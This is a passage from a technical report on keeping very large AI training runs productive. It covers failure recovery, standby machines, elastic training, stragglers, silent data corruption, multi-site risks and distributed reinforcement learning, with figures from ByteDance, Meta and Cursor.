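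For a hang, ByteRobust compares what each machine's processes were doing when training stopped. Most healthy machines will have stopped at the same point, so the system finds the group containing the machines that didn't and replaces the whole group. On a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Losing six or seven good machines for a while wastes much less machine time than leaving all 1,200 idle during a longer search.

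The replacements come from a pool of standby machines that have already passed their tests and loaded the software. ByteDance estimates how many machines might fail in a day and keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of days, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. In its tests, restarting with standbys was about 11 times as fast as putting the whole job back in the queue.

ByteRobust also shortens deliberate restarts. On 16,384 GPUs, changing the code without releasing the machines took 65 seconds, compared with 768 for a full restart. Less urgent changes wait up to a day for the next failure, so one stop can cover both the recovery and the update.

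With these methods, ByteDance's three-month dense job reached an ETTR of up to 97%. The system handled 175 incidents during that job, so if 3% of the time was lost overall, each incident took up about 22 minutes on average. The mixture-of-experts job had a somewhat lower ETTR because its newer, more heavily customised code led to more rollbacks and manual restarts.

At 100,000 GPUs with the same rate of incidents per GPU, ByteDance's job would stop every 71 minutes. If it still lost 22 minutes at each stop, its effective training time ratio (ETTR) would fall from 97% to about 69%.

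In Beam's record, restart times don't account for all the lost time. Reflection's median recovery took 9.7 minutes. If all 103 recoveries had taken that long, they would have used about 3% of the run, but goodput was only about 83% even excluding the time the cluster spent on other work. The rest of the loss must come from repeated work, unusually long recoveries and other delays. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% after engineers made fixes.

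### Continuing on fewer chips

Elastic training, which Google's failure simulation used as a baseline, avoids a full restart by dropping only the affected group of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* divides this process into a shrink phase, when the affected group leaves, and a grow phase, when a repaired group joins.

In Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs, a failure and recovery go as follows:

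1. The healthy groups wait up to 60 seconds for the missing one, then agree on which groups are still working. They repeat the step if they hadn't finished exchanging gradients.
2. They continue training, with a smaller batch because one group is missing.
3. The failed group gets a replacement machine and restarts. It then copies the current training state from a healthy group while that group computes its next step.
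4. The returning group contributes a gradient of zero at the end of that step. Adding zero doesn't change the total, so all groups make the same update and begin the next step together.

Meta ran a test on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The chips formed 12 groups of 8,192, each training a model with several trillion parameters. When Meta shut down one group, the other 11 continued at their normal speed of about 450 TFLOP/s per GPU.

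The researchers estimate that elastic training raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. In each 18-minute period, all 12 groups train for eight minutes, everything stops for three, and 11 groups train for the other seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%.

The three-minute figure is somewhat optimistic. In the test, training stopped for about three minutes when the group failed and another 100 seconds when it returned, nearly five minutes in all. The researchers traced 90 seconds of that total to a bug and to a feature that smooths changes in power use. They had fixes for both but hadn't repeated the full-scale test. With the measured stops, the same formula gives 72%, still over 1.6 times the useful work a full restart would allow.

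With smaller groups, each fault would take out fewer chips, but every group needs enough memory for the whole training state. Meta settled on 10 to 20 groups. A developer whose chips can hold only one copy of the model can't use this method.

Elastic training also changes the batch size whenever a group leaves or returns, which could affect the model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs, using mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Even when the researchers removed three groups at a time for 4,000 steps, the final models were about as good as those trained without failures. Progress fluctuated after each change, but lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) while groups were missing reduced the fluctuations. The result is encouraging, but these models were far smaller than those that would need 100,000 GPUs.

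All the groups still stop together for a few minutes at each failure, whereas the independent learners in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* don't have to.

### Failures across several sites

A run over several sites also depends on each site's power, cooling and storage, and on the links between sites. These systems fail much less often than chips, but one failure can stop a whole site for hours. Suppose 100,000 GPUs are spread equally over four sites, and each site has one six-hour outage a month. The outages would add only four stops to the roughly 1,500 caused by GPU faults that month. But a synchronous job that needed every site would lose 24 hours, or 3.3% of the month. An elastic job would lose a quarter of its chips during those hours, or 0.8% of its capacity for the month.

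Link failures inside a site don't have to stop a job. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that Nvidia's network took no more than three milliseconds after a failure to return to the highest speed its remaining links allowed. Many links recover by themselves, so ByteRobust replaces a machine only after repeated network alerts, such as two within five minutes.

Sites usually have fewer alternative routes between them. In the earlier two-site example, the sites took 1.6 seconds to exchange gradients over a 10 Tb/s link. If two cables shared that traffic and one failed, the exchange would take 3.2 seconds. Each step would then take 14% longer if none of the exchange overlapped with computation. A single accident could cut both cables if they ran through the same trench.

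Distance also makes it slower to load a checkpoint from another site. Llama 405B's parameters and optimiser state total 5.67 TB. Copying them over a 25 Gb/s link would take 30 minutes, longer than the 28 minutes that a job on 100,000 GPUs would run between interruptions. Each site therefore needs its own recent copy for ordinary faults, and a second copy elsewhere in case the whole site fails.

Splitting a job among sites also increases the number of standby machines it needs. Under ByteDance's method, a job on 1,024 machines needs four standbys, while a job on 256 machines needs two. Four sites of 256 machines would therefore need eight in total, and eight sites of 128 would need 16. With four sites, all the pools would be large enough on only about 96% of days, compared with 99% for the single pool. Standbys also have to match the chips they replace, so a site with several types of chip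 needs a separate pool for each type.

Newer hardware can need many more spares because each rack works as a unit. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) models a Meta cluster with four buildings, each holding 256 racks of 72 GPUs. A spare rack can replace only racks in its own building. If repairs took 24 hours, about 11 racks per building would be out of service on average. One plan holds 8.6% of racks (22 per building) in reserve. If repairs in one building took 48 hours, about 21 of its racks would be out on average, which would use up nearly all of its spares.

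A better plan in the same study keeps eight GPUs in every rack as spares and holds back only 1.4% of the racks. It leaves more GPUs idle but delivers about 2% more useful work, partly because the working GPUs can use the power the idle ones don't need. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says companies can end up buying 10 to 20% extra hardware as a buffer against failures.

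A job may leave some working racks unused, even after setting aside spares, if it has to use racks in groups of a fixed size. Suppose a building has 256 racks, keeps 20 as spares, and the job uses racks in groups of 32. The other 236 racks make only seven full groups, or 224 racks, which leaves 12 racks with 864 GPUs unused. Four such buildings would have 48 unused racks in total, which is enough for another group, but no single building would have the 32 it needs.

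## Slow machines, silent errors and uneven operating standards

Some faults slow a run or corrupt its results without stopping it. They are harder to notice than a stop, partly because fleet-wide averages hide them. If each of 10,000 GPUs has a one-in-1,000 chance of running 10% slow at any moment, the fleet's average speed falls by only 0.01%. But about ten GPUs are slow at a time, so nearly every step of a synchronous run takes 11% longer. Meta (2024) calls machines that are only slightly slower than the rest "extremely damaging" for this reason.

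### Signs in the logs

The most useful log shows how long each machine spends computing and transferring data in each step. Several of the signs in the table come from *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of ByteDance's training jobs.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | How to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot or power-limited chip | One machine computes slowly in almost every step | Compare its temperature, clock speed and power with those of identical chips |
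| Weak link | The transfer itself is slow, not counting the wait for other machines | Check the link's error counts, then test it alone |
| Overloaded pipeline stage | The same stage is slow in every copy of the model | Move a layer and time the run again |
| Uneven data | Different machines are slow in each step, and a microbatch that is slow forwards is also slow backwards | Compare computing times with sequence lengths |
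| Software pauses | Forward passes stall on different machines at different steps, but backward passes don't | Match the stalls with the times when the software frees memory |
| Silent data corruption | Jumps in the loss or gradients, invalid numbers, or no sign at all | Repeat the step on an identical machine and compare the results |

Heat can also slow a whole site at once, so that no single machine stands out. TweakTown reported in 2024 that midday temperatures changed training speed by 1 to 2% during the Llama 405B run. Engineers would find that pattern only by comparing speed with the time of day.

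A slow machine can go unnoticed if operators don't log the speed of each training step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in which operators repeatedly removed certain machines because they were slow. They had no such log, so they noticed the problem only when one training session ran slower than another.

### ByteDance's five-month straggler study

Lin and colleagues wanted to know how fast ByteDance's jobs would have run without stragglers. They couldn't rerun the jobs, so they simulated them:

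1. A profiling tool recorded when each computation and transfer began and ended, in about a tenth of the steps.
2. For transfers, the researchers subtracted the time a machine had spent waiting for the others to start.
3. They replaced the time of each operation with a typical value for its kind. They used the average for computations and the median for transfers, because a few very long transfers would distort an average.
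4. They simulated the job with these values, starting each operation as soon as the ones it depended on had finished.
5. They divided the job's original time by the new time to get the slowdown, S. The share of GPU time wasted is 1 − 1/S.

Suppose four GPUs take 10, 10, 10 and 14 seconds to compute a step. The average is 11 seconds, so S is 14 ÷ 11 = 1.27 and the waste is 21%. That figure is correct if the fourth GPU has too much work, because dividing the work evenly would give every GPU 11 seconds' worth. If the fourth GPU is faulty, repairing it would cut the step to 10 seconds, so the method underestimates the waste. The error is tiny in a job with thousands of GPUs, where one slow GPU barely changes the average.

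To find causes, the researchers replaced the times for only one group, such as the last pipeline stage, and checked how much of the lost time this recovered. They tested the method by deliberately slowing one GPU in a real job. The measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulator estimated 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

The study covers 3,079 pretraining jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU time. The worst tenth of jobs lost at least 21% of their GPU time, and the worst hundredth lost at least 45%. Larger jobs weren't clearly affected more, perhaps because ByteDance's engineers watch and tune them more closely.

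| Cause | Share of slowed jobs | Gain from a fix tested on one job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overloaded last pipeline stage | main cause in 39.3% | 9.9% |
| Uneven sequence lengths | 21.4% affected | 23.9% |
| Pauses to free memory | no estimate | 12.6% |
| Faulty machines | main cause in 1.7% | none tested |

The last stage also computes the model's predictions, which in one test took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer. Engineers can give the last stage fewer layers, but they can only move whole layers, so some imbalance usually remains.

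Uneven sequence lengths matter most for models that train on long texts. Part of the computation grows with the square of a sequence's length, so for that part, one sequence of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as much computation as 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens. The fix was to redistribute the sequences so that each copy of the model had about the same amount of computation.

The pauses occur because Python, the language that controls the training job, stops from time to time to free unused memory. Each stop often lasts hundreds of milliseconds, and each process stops on its own schedule. If 128 processes each paused once every 100 steps at random, 72% of steps would include a pause, compared with only 1% if they all paused together. ByteDance can make the processes pause together, but the right interval differs between jobs and too long an interval can crash a job, so most users leave the option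 off.

Faulty machines were rarely the main cause of a slowdown, but when they were, the job took about three times as long as it should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slowed job.

Conditions on ByteDance's cluster were close to ideal. It ran only training jobs, each job used one type of GPU and had its machines to itself, and the network had spare capacity. A run on mixed hardware can have all the same problems, as well as chips that are slower by design and network links shared with other users. The 10.4% is therefore better read as a starting point than as an estimate for a mixed fleet. It may also be low for ByteDance itself, because the researchers excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times and couldn't detect some slow GPUs inside tensor-parallel groups.

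An earlier study, FALCON, looked at a shared cluster, where network problems caused more of the slowdowns. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, 59% of the jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow hardware, and they took 35% longer on average. But Lin and colleagues point out that FALCON had only 27 jobs of that size, so 59% is about 16 jobs.

ByteDance has turned part of the method into a monitoring service. It draws a grid with one cell per worker, coloured by slowdown. A faulty machine, an overloaded stage and uneven data each produce a different pattern. In its first month, the service helped engineers find faulty machines in three cases. The method assumes that all machines should take the same time for the same work, so in a mixed fleet engineers would have to compare each chip with others of its own type.

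Stragglers lower MFU, not goodput. A capacity estimate based on MFU measured over a real run therefore already includes this loss, and subtracting another 10% would count it twice.

### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip can also produce a wrong result without any error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most such errors in large runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's life. A machine can therefore pass its tests on arrival and start making errors months later.

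The damage from a silent error depends partly on which bit is wrong. In BF16, a common 16-bit training format, an error in the last bit changes a number by less than 1%. An error in the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, can turn 0.001 into about 3 × 10^35. In data parallelism, a wrong gradient from one chip goes into the sum that every copy of the model uses. All the copies make the same wrong update, so comparing them afterwards won't reveal the error.

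*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that harmful errors can cause invalid numbers or brief jumps in the loss and gradients. The paper's detector flags suspicious updates and repeats the latest step. One false alarm in every 1,000 steps would add only 0.1% to training time, while discovering an error six hours later could mean throwing away six hours of work.

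Some errors cause no such jump. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports that the loss can look normal while the model's weights drift away from those of an error-free run. A detector that looks for sudden changes could miss this drift.

Another defence against silent errors is to protect the most vulnerable calculations all the time. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults at different points in training. In the forward pass, the lasting damage came from faults in the calculations that determine how much each token draws on the others. In the backward pass, the fault's location mattered much less than the size of the gradients. Their system repeats the vulnerable forward calculations and rescales the gradients, which adds 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time, or about two to seven days to a 100-day run.

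Both teams used models with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, so it isn't clear how well either defence would work at frontier size. Faulty chips are also harder to find in mixed fleets. The surest way to find one is to repeat its work on another chip and look for any difference, but chips from different makers round numbers differently even when they work correctly. Each site therefore needs a trusted machine of every type it runs.

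### Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, has several features that make training difficult. According to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), it has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in linked buildings, and Meta plans to reach about a million. Some of the buildings are conventional data centres, some are designed for AI, and some are light structures that Meta could put up quickly. The cluster uses two generations of Nvidia system, the GB200 and GB300, and a third, Vera Rubin, is due soon. *Building Prometheus* (Meta, 2026) describes an extra network layer that joins two different kinds of network across the buildings.

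Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there with goodput above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000, cutting interruptions by 13%. At these rates, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 32 minutes instead of every 28.

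These are strong results for such a varied cluster, but they don't show that mixing generations has no downside. Meta doesn't compare Prometheus with a uniform cluster, and goodput doesn't account for steps that are merely slow.

ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which draws on Meta and The Register, gives more detail on how Meta keeps the cluster running:

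- **Spares.** Only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each system work at any time. The other eight wait to replace any that fail. If Meta's 85% goodput counts only the working GPUs, just 76% of the installed GPU time was productive.
- **Links.** The cluster has more than 600,000 connections between GPUs, and even a slightly weak signal can make a connection reset repeatedly. If each one had a problem only once in five years, there would still be about 330 a day. Meta monitors them continuously and stress-tests new systems to find weak ones before they join a job.
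- **Power.** Tens of thousands of GPUs that start or stop together can overload the electrical equipment, so Meta also has to control sudden changes in power use.

ServerNews also reports that interruptions fell 99% over about a year, from roughly 1,000 a day per 8,000 GPUs to 11. The table converts its figures and Meta's to the same units.

| Figure | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption |
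| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase, ServerNews | 1,000 | 192 |
| About a year later, ServerNews | 11 | 17,000 |
| Muse Wonder runs, Lee and colleagues | 4.1 | 47,000 |
| After further fixes, Lee and colleagues | 3.6 | 54,000 |
| Meta's target, ServerNews | 2 | 96,000 |

The target fits Meta's stated aim of 100,000 GPU-hours, but 11 stops a day doesn't fit its average of 47,000 GPU-hours. The 11 may come from an earlier date or include events that Meta's average leaves out. The starting figure of 1,000 stops a day probably includes stops in many smaller jobs, because a single job on 8,000 GPUs couldn't have made progress if it stopped every 86 seconds. The 99% fall suggests that the cluster was very unreliable when it was new, but it is a poor measure of how much large jobs benefited.

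### How operators differ

Few operators have Meta's engineers or its control over the hardware. SemiAnalysis rates GPU rental companies on ten criteria, including networking, reliability and monitoring. Of the 85 providers covered in its November 2025 edition, *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists one in the platinum tier, five in gold, 12 in silver and 19 in bronze. Bronze is the lowest tier that SemiAnalysis directly recommends, and more than half of the providers did not reach it. SemiAnalysis has since moved on to a third edition, and individual companies may have improved.

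Operating standards can also vary within one company. SemiAnalysis found that providers with both Nvidia and AMD chips managed the AMD chips much less well, often without detailed monitoring or automatic repair. A developer who adds AMD chips to a run may get worse maintenance as well as different hardware. Hoffman and Smith warn in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) that the largest cloud companies market their capacity as uniform even though the hardware varies and customers can't see the condition of the machines.

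**Acceptance tests.** Many operators test new machines by running them at full load for a while (burn-in) and checking that they can exchange data. *Guard* (2026) reports that these tests often miss slow machines because they mainly check whether the hardware works correctly. Guard measures each machine's speed before it joins a run and monitors it during training. The difference in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%, and MFU rose by a factor of up to 1.7.

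A firmware fix takes time to reach every machine. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, describes a rollout that stopped automatically after six days because too many machines had restarted badly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours when the update reached them. The engineers changed the check to exclude machines that were unhealthy beforehand, and finished nine days later. For about two weeks, one operator's fleet had two versions of the firmware, and a run across several operators could easily have more.

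**Power and cooling.** *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta plans power 6 to 12 months before a new chip is generally available and adjusts the settings again after installation. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* (2025) reported that Meta's light structures, designed for fast construction, had no backup generators and might have to stop work on the hottest days.

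Meta removes a machine from its research clusters immediately after a serious warning, but waits until the current job ends if the warning is minor, according to Kokolis and colleagues. That works well for short jobs, but in a run that lasts months, a slightly slow machine could stay for the whole run unless someone chooses to replace it. Netflix, which runs far smaller training jobs than Meta, also uses several layers of health checks and automatic repair, according to InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026).

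The hastily built Chinese sites show what can happen without experienced operators. The reports about them are from 2024 and describe the worst cases, so they aren't evidence about the large campuses that Chinese companies run today. But a developer offered chips at one of the older sites shouldn't assume the chips are in good condition.

### A trillion-parameter model on a shared European machine

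Good engineers can get a lot out of a machine that suits the job poorly. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work by EUROPA, a group made up of the company Domyn and two German research institutes. They used JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany that hundreds of research projects share. Their mixture-of-experts model has 952 billion parameters, with 33 billion active for each token.

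JUPITER's designers built it for science in general. Each GPU has only about 25 GB/s of bandwidth to other servers, a quarter to a half of what the AI clusters described earlier provide between racks. The CPUs beside the GPUs have 120 GB of memory each, although Nvidia sells versions with up to 480 GB.

On 384 GPUs, the team's first version processed 90 tokens per second per GPU. They then cut most of the optimiser's communication, moved some activations to CPU memory, and freed about 14 GiB on each GPU, roughly 16% of its memory. With these and other changes, throughput reached about 1,300 tokens per second.

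At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 256 TFLOP/s per GPU, or an MFU of 26% relative to the chip's 16-bit peak. The first version's MFU was under 2%. The real figures are probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the extra attention arithmetic for sequences of 65,536 tokens. Reflection's Beam, also a mixture-of-experts model, had an MFU of 21% on newer and better-connected chips, though the two models differ too much for a close comparison.

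The 1,300 tokens per second is a speed for one copy of the model, not the result of a finished run. At that rate, 384 GPUs would take about 23 days to process a trillion tokens, and Beam trained on nearly 24 trillion. A full run would need many more GPUs for months, on a machine that hundreds of other projects are waiting to use. The work is good evidence that public hardware can train such a model at a reasonable speed, but JUPITER is a single site, so the work doesn't show that several European machines could do it together.

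### Checks before a new site joins a run

Specifications and an operator's assurances aren't enough to justify admitting a site to a synchronous run. The checks below go from single machines to the whole job, so that small tests catch most problems before large-scale tests begin.

| Check | What to do | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inventory | Read the chip model, memory, firmware and driver versions from every machine | A complete list, with every difference explained |
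| 2. Speed of each machine | Run part of the real model at full load for several hours, including the hottest part of the day | Speed, temperature and clock speed for each chip, compared with others of its type |
| 3. Correct results | Repeat a fixed calculation many times | Identical answers from all chips of the same type |
| 4. Links | Test every connection alone, then all of them together | Bandwidth, errors and resets for each link |
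| 5. Power and cooling | Start and stop the whole site's load at once | Power and temperature records, and the plan for a power cut or heatwave |
| 6. Trial run | Train the real model at this site alone for a week or more | Time of every step, MFU, and the cause of each interruption |
| 7. Repairs | Switch off a machine and a link without warning the staff | Time to detect, replace and resume, and a count of spares on site |
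| 8. Joining | Add the site to the main run for a short period | Tokens per second for the whole run, with and without the site |

The trial run has to be long enough to measure the failure rate. If a site with 5,000 GPUs is as reliable as Prometheus was during the Muse Wonder runs, it will have an interruption about every nine hours, or 18 in a week. A site half as reliable would have about 36, a difference too large to be chance. With only 500 GPUs each, the two sites would have about two and four interruptions in a week, too few to tell them apart. A small site therefore needs a longer trial, or records from its earlier jobs.

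The last check can rule out a site that has passed all the others. Suppose a run has 20,000 chips and a new site offers 2,000 of the same type. If the larger run processes 10% more data in each step but each step takes 10% longer, the new chips add no throughput, and the run now depends on one more operator.

The results of the first four checks are worth keeping because the operator can repeat the checks after each firmware update or repair and compare each machine's new results with its old ones. That comparison would have kept Vashishtha's team from suspecting a harmless update.

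## AI training work that suits scattered hardware

A site that fails those checks can still contribute to a frontier model, because much of the work behind one happens outside any single tightly linked run. Developers also run small experiments, test each new version, and have models generate practice answers and synthetic data. Most of this work divides into pieces that need little communication between them. That is the best argument against reducing a total compute figure to account for distance and mixed chips. Fireworks AI, which sells this kind of computing, argues that teams can use distributed capacity "instead of waiting for one mega cluster".

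The argument holds for much of a developer's computing, but only partly for reinforcement learning and not for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

### Reinforcement learning as a division of labour

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. SemiAnalysis describes a loop with three parts, a generator, an environment and a trainer:

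1. The generators, chips that run the current model, produce attempts at each task.
2. The environment scores each attempt, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests.
3. The trainer, a linked cluster, updates the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators.

Only the trainer needs all its chips to work in sync. Each group of generating chips holds a full copy of the model and works independently, so the groups can differ in speed and location, and one can drop out without stopping the others. *RLBoost* (2025) therefore generates on cheap cloud GPUs that the provider can take back at any moment.

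Generation also takes most of the time in an RL step. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, in which generation took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of the step. The whole step therefore lasted nearly four hours.

Generation takes up that 87% of the time, but it does only about a quarter of the arithmetic if the trainer uses every token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generation is slow because the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, so they spend much of their time waiting for that data.

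### Traffic for a trillion-parameter model

The attempts are small. In *RobustRL*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained on batches of 512 attempts, each up to 65,536 tokens long. At four bytes per token, even a batch of full-length attempts is only 134 MB.

The weights are much larger. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take 2 TB, the same as the gradients in the earlier two-site example. But the trainer sends the weights once per RL step, which lasts minutes or hours, whereas synchronous sites exchange gradients every few seconds. The table assumes a 25 Gb/s link and no computation during the transfer.

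| What the trainer sends | Size | Transfer time | Compared with a 10-minute step | Compared with Kimi K2's step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the weights | 2,000 GB | 640 s | 107% | 5% |
| Only the values that changed | 48 GB | 15 s | 3% | 0.1% |

The 48 GB is 2.4% of the full size, the ratio Jiang and colleagues measured on a 120-billion-parameter model when 3% of its values changed. Real runs usually change fewer. In six models, 0.6 to 1.2% of values changed per step at the start of RL, though the share later rose to about 2% in two models.

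Few values change because RL updates are very small and the generators use rounded weights. In the usual 16-bit format, stored numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.000001, a typical size in RL, has about a one-in-60 chance of changing the stored value. The trainer can keep a more precise copy, in which the small updates still add up.

Sending a full copy of a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions took 87.5 minutes. Sending only the changes took 150 to 300 seconds, even when Jiang and colleagues changed 3 to 5% of the values, and the generators got exactly the same weights. Finding the changes also takes time, so full copies were faster on links above about 200 Gb/s with 32 training GPUs.

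The best real example is Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run on a model of about a trillion parameters, with GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Generators in the United States and Europe downloaded each update from cloud storage, and the updates were only "a handful of gigabytes". Cursor started from an existing model, Kimi K2.5, so this run is evidence about RL, not pretraining.

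Mixture-of-experts models can add a lot of traffic from the generators to the trainer. Small rounding differences can make the two choose different experts for the same token, so Cursor's generators also send the trainer their expert choices. With 60 expert layers, eight choices per layer and two bytes per choice, that takes 960 bytes per token, or 32 GB for the full-length batch above. Most batches would be far smaller, as the median output in RobustRL's coding test was 260 tokens.

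### Generating with slightly old weights

Generators don't have to wait for each update. In an example from *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters takes 45 seconds to generate a batch and 40 seconds to train on it. Sending the weights over a fast network takes 1.3 seconds, so a step takes about 86 seconds when these stages run in turn. If the generators start the next batch straight away, using weights that are one update old, a step takes about 45 seconds.

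A slow link disrupts this schedule. At 1 Gb/s, sending the full model takes 128 seconds, so new weights arrive 168 seconds after the trainer starts work. By then, the generators could have finished three more batches with the old weights.

AuroraRL sends only the changed values, which cuts traffic 79-fold for this model. It also matches each generator's workload to its speed and connection. In tests across up to four regions, throughput was within 8.91% of that of an ideal single data centre. The tested models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence that the method works than that a frontier model would see the same percentage.

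Old weights also affect learning because the attempts come from a slightly different model than the one the trainer is updating. Ruan and colleagues warn that a lag of several steps harms quality. RobustRL's tests on an 8-billion-parameter model support this, since scores rose more slowly when the trainer and generators were up to five steps apart. Cursor's scheduler balances generation speed against the age of the weights.

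Differences in arithmetic may disrupt RL more than slow links do. Cursor found that a faster, approximate form of division in its 4-bit calculations made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps. A developer who generates samples on one maker's chips and trains on another's would have to check for similar problems.

### TensorHub

Generators can't use partly updated weights, so they sit idle until a transfer finishes. ByteDance's TensorHub, described in *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shortens this wait. It tracks which GPUs hold each version of the weights and directs each generator to the nearest or least busy of them. A generator can start passing on weights before its own copy is complete. When weights move between data centres, one group of generators fetches them over the slow link and the others copy from that group.

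| Test | GPUs | Wait with an older method | Wait with TensorHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trillion-parameter model | 768 training, 256 generating | 5.3 s for all 1,024 | 3.1 s on average for the 256 |
| 260 billion parameters, some GPUs temporary | 64 training, up to 32 generating | up to 7.2 s | about 1.5 s |
| 9 billion parameters, two data centres | 16 training, 8 generating | 7.8 s for each generating GPU | 2.5 s for two, 0.45 s for six |

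In the trillion-parameter test, TensorHub cut total GPU waiting time by a factor of 6.7. The effect on the whole run is smaller, because 5.3 seconds is under 1% of a 10-minute step. The researchers built the model by duplicating layers of a smaller one, so the test measured transfers rather than learning.

The test between data centres is more relevant to scattered hardware. TensorHub shortened each step from 68 to 60 seconds, and copying the weights in the background cut total waiting time by a factor of up to 19. But the test used only 24 GPUs, and each machine had a 200 Gb/s connection, eight times the speed assumed in the traffic table.

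### RobustRL

ByteDance's ByteRobust system restarts the whole job after a machine fails, which in RL can lose hours of unfinished attempts. RobustRL restarts only the part that failed. If a generator fails, others take over its tasks. If the trainer fails, the generators keep working while it reloads a checkpoint saved after the latest step. RobustRL can also use one of the generating machines to replace the trainer's broken machine, which avoids waiting for a new one.

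Chen and colleagues built a testbed of 256 Nvidia H20 GPUs and ran the main comparisons on 128 of them. They made a trainer fail every 10 steps. On a mathematics task with an 8-billion-parameter model, effective training time was over 80%, compared with about 60% for ByteRobust. Runs finished 8.4 to 17.4% sooner.

The test had roughly one failure an hour, far more than normal for a cluster of that size. At the rate Meta reported for 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, 256 GPUs would have a failure about once every 117 hours. The researchers found little benefit when failures were rare, but failures would be frequent in a very large run. If an RL step on 100,000 GPUs took as long as Kimi K2's, there would be about 13 failures in every step at Meta's rate.

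### Chips assigned by role

RL is a much better use for mixed hardware than a single synchronous run because generators and trainers have different hardware needs. The H20, for example, can be a good generator but a poor trainer because its memory is fast and its arithmetic is slow. ByteDance's two-site test used Hopper GPUs optimised for training in one data centre and for generation in the other. In the RobustRL paper's example, H800s train in one cluster while H20s generate in another. This arrangement would need a few spare H800s in the trainer's data centre, because a generator can replace a failed trainer only if it has the same type of chip and is in the same data centre.

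Anthropic generates RL attempts on Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, according to *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026), which doesn't give the number of chips. Cost is one likely reason for the choice. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 and Google's TPUs match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens.

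Cursor does more RL when few customers are using its products and less when many are, according to a testimonial that its researcher Federico Cassano gave for Fireworks AI. A fleet built for serving can therefore use its spare capacity for training at quiet times, without any change to its hardware.

### Synthetic data, small experiments and evaluation

**Synthetic data**, text that a model generates for later training, is even easier to spread across sites than RL. The model doesn't change while generating it, so each site needs to receive the weights only once. At ChinaTalk's rate of 800,000 tokens per H100-equivalent per hour, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about five days to generate a trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the text would total 4 TB, which a 25 Gb/s link could carry in 21 minutes.

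A small experiment needs linked chips, but they can all be at one site. Training Google's 2-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^21 operations. A centre with 100 H100s could repeat that run in 22 hours at an MFU of 40%, and 50 such centres could run 50 variations at once.

Software can be a bigger obstacle than size, because researchers keep changing the model's design and need tools that support whatever they try. Chen and Patel say Amazon's Trainium chips used to be a poor fit for this reason. Amazon's newer software supports ordinary code written in PyTorch, the standard framework in AI research, but Chen and Patel still ran into bugs and consider the software far less mature than Nvidia's.

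Evaluation also divides easily, because each test question is a separate task. During the Composer 2 run, Cursor moved GPUs to a separate deployment for each version it wanted to test, and sent the weights there from another region.

### What still needs linked chips

The RL trainer has most of the same requirements as a pretraining cluster. In the trillion-parameter TensorHub test, the trainer used 768 of the 1,024 GPUs, although these also generated attempts between updates. Adding generators elsewhere helps only until the trainer can't keep up. After that, a developer needs a larger or faster trainer.

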